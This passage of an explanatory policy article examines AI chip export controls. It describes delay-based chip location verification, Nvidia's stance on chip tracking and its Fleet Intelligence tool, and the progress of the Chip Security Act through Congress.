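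Congress was also examining Commerce's role. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Lutnick for not banning exports to Megaspeed, and Lutnick was due to testify on December 10, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*. By the time of Huang's hearing, the date was December 17, and the Senate committee had authorized a subpoena in case Lutnick did not appear. Senator Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, told Huang he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

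### How signal delay limits distance

Investigators would rely less on invoices and memories if a chip could help prove where it was. One proposed check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. The signature shows which chip answered. The time shows how far away the chip could be, since no signal travels faster than light:

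Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber and 300 through air. Suppose a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds. The message took at most five milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away by fiber. A cautious verifier would use the speed through air, which gives a limit of 1,500 kilometers. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

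| Reply time at Singapore | Farthest distance by fiber | Farthest distance at the speed of light in air | Could the chip be in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes, but it could also be next door |

The last row shows the method's main weakness, which is that a slow answer can't prove a chip is far from the server. Cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply, so a slow answer may come from Hainan or from a badly connected building in Malaysia. A fast answer can still prove that a chip is close to the server. This is useful to BIS because an honest customer can show that its chips are where it said they would be, and inspectors can concentrate on the rest.

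The check requires trusted servers reasonably close to the customers. It also requires the chip's key to stay secret, because another machine with the key could respond in the chip's place. A chip that is switched off or offline can't respond, and some customers disconnect their computers for good security reasons. Like an inspection, even a perfect check would not show who was renting the chip.

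### What Nvidia said about feasibility

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne examined this method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report for the think tank IAPS, and judged it practical. They thought leading AI chips probably already had most of the security features the method would need. Researchers could reach these conclusions without Nvidia's cooperation because the physics is simple and the company publishes a good deal about its chips' security.

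The members of Congress who introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 said the technology for checking a chip's location existed. Nvidia did not confirm this publicly. That August, its chief security officer, David Reber, published an essay against building "kill switches" and "backdoors" into chips, arguing that hackers would find and exploit them.

His argument is strong against a kill switch, which would let someone disable a hospital's computers remotely, but weaker against a location check, which only requires the chip to sign a number. Still, any new feature can contain mistakes, and foreign customers may dislike owning machines that report to servers in another country. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia that July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to distance itself from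 location checks, whatever its engineers thought of them.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built its own version, optional software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Yet in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

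In private, however, Nvidia's representatives answered technical questions about chip tracking with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill. He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported his account, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review.

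Foster supports the bill and his account is unconfirmed, but it fits the software Nvidia had already built. The association's statement may also have been true. The association represented many chipmakers, some of which may have no secure key in their products, and software that helps a cooperative customer track its chips may fail against a dishonest one. But an official who read only the association's letter would have known less about what Nvidia could do than Foster did after talking to its engineers.

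BIS could have tested much of this itself. A national laboratory with a few H100s and some rented servers could measure reply times across Southeast Asia in weeks. For location checks, the government needs Nvidia's cooperation more than its knowledge. It could not easily add a new check to chips already in customers' hands, because they accept only firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip) that Nvidia has signed.

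### What Nvidia offered in November 2026

On November 30, the day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool, which dates from 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it is free. Nvidia also said it would continue visiting customers to check that its products were still where they were supposed to be.

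Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data center chips when Nvidia made the announcement. That is about a tenth of the number of H20s Nvidia had sold in China by early 2025, and a very small share of all its chips. Coverage should grow now that some customers have to use Fleet Intelligence. But the requirement, as announced, applies to neoclouds and not to other foreign buyers, such as a manufacturer that runs its own data center.

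The tool's evidence would also reach BIS through companies, since Nvidia's software would produce it and a customer would hand it over. This would be much better than a certificate from the customer if the chips sign their replies and BIS can check the signatures and delays itself. If BIS sees only a summary on Nvidia's dashboard, it will still be relying on the seller, though with more precise figures. Nvidia's announcement does not specify which the agency would get.

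### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under the main provisions, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. The requirement would apply only as far as practicable, using techniques feasible on the day the bill became law.

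Chips that respond to timed messages would qualify under the law, as would periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's site. According to Newsroom America, companies' attestations could also count. Commerce would choose among these options, and if it chose attestations, BIS would get more of the evidence it already has trouble checking.

Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when only surprise visits would catch a determined cheat. That seems right, although the quoted wording wouldn't stop BIS from arriving unannounced. Rehman also suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines in the original bill, but offers no evidence.

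The word "feasible" may matter more than the deadlines, because Commerce would have to decide what was technically possible on a particular date, after consulting State, Defense and Energy. The chipmakers would certainly offer their opinion, which Energy's laboratories could test if Commerce asked them to and Nvidia supplied the details of its firmware.

In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip measures being considered for the Senate's annual defense bill. On December 3 Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip restrictions for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add three export-control bills and needed only Scott's approval. The Chip Security Act was probably one of the three,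 but it was not yet law.

In its November 30 announcement, Nvidia said it looked forward to working with Congress against smuggling and supported legislation on remote access to chips. It did not endorse the Chip Security Act.
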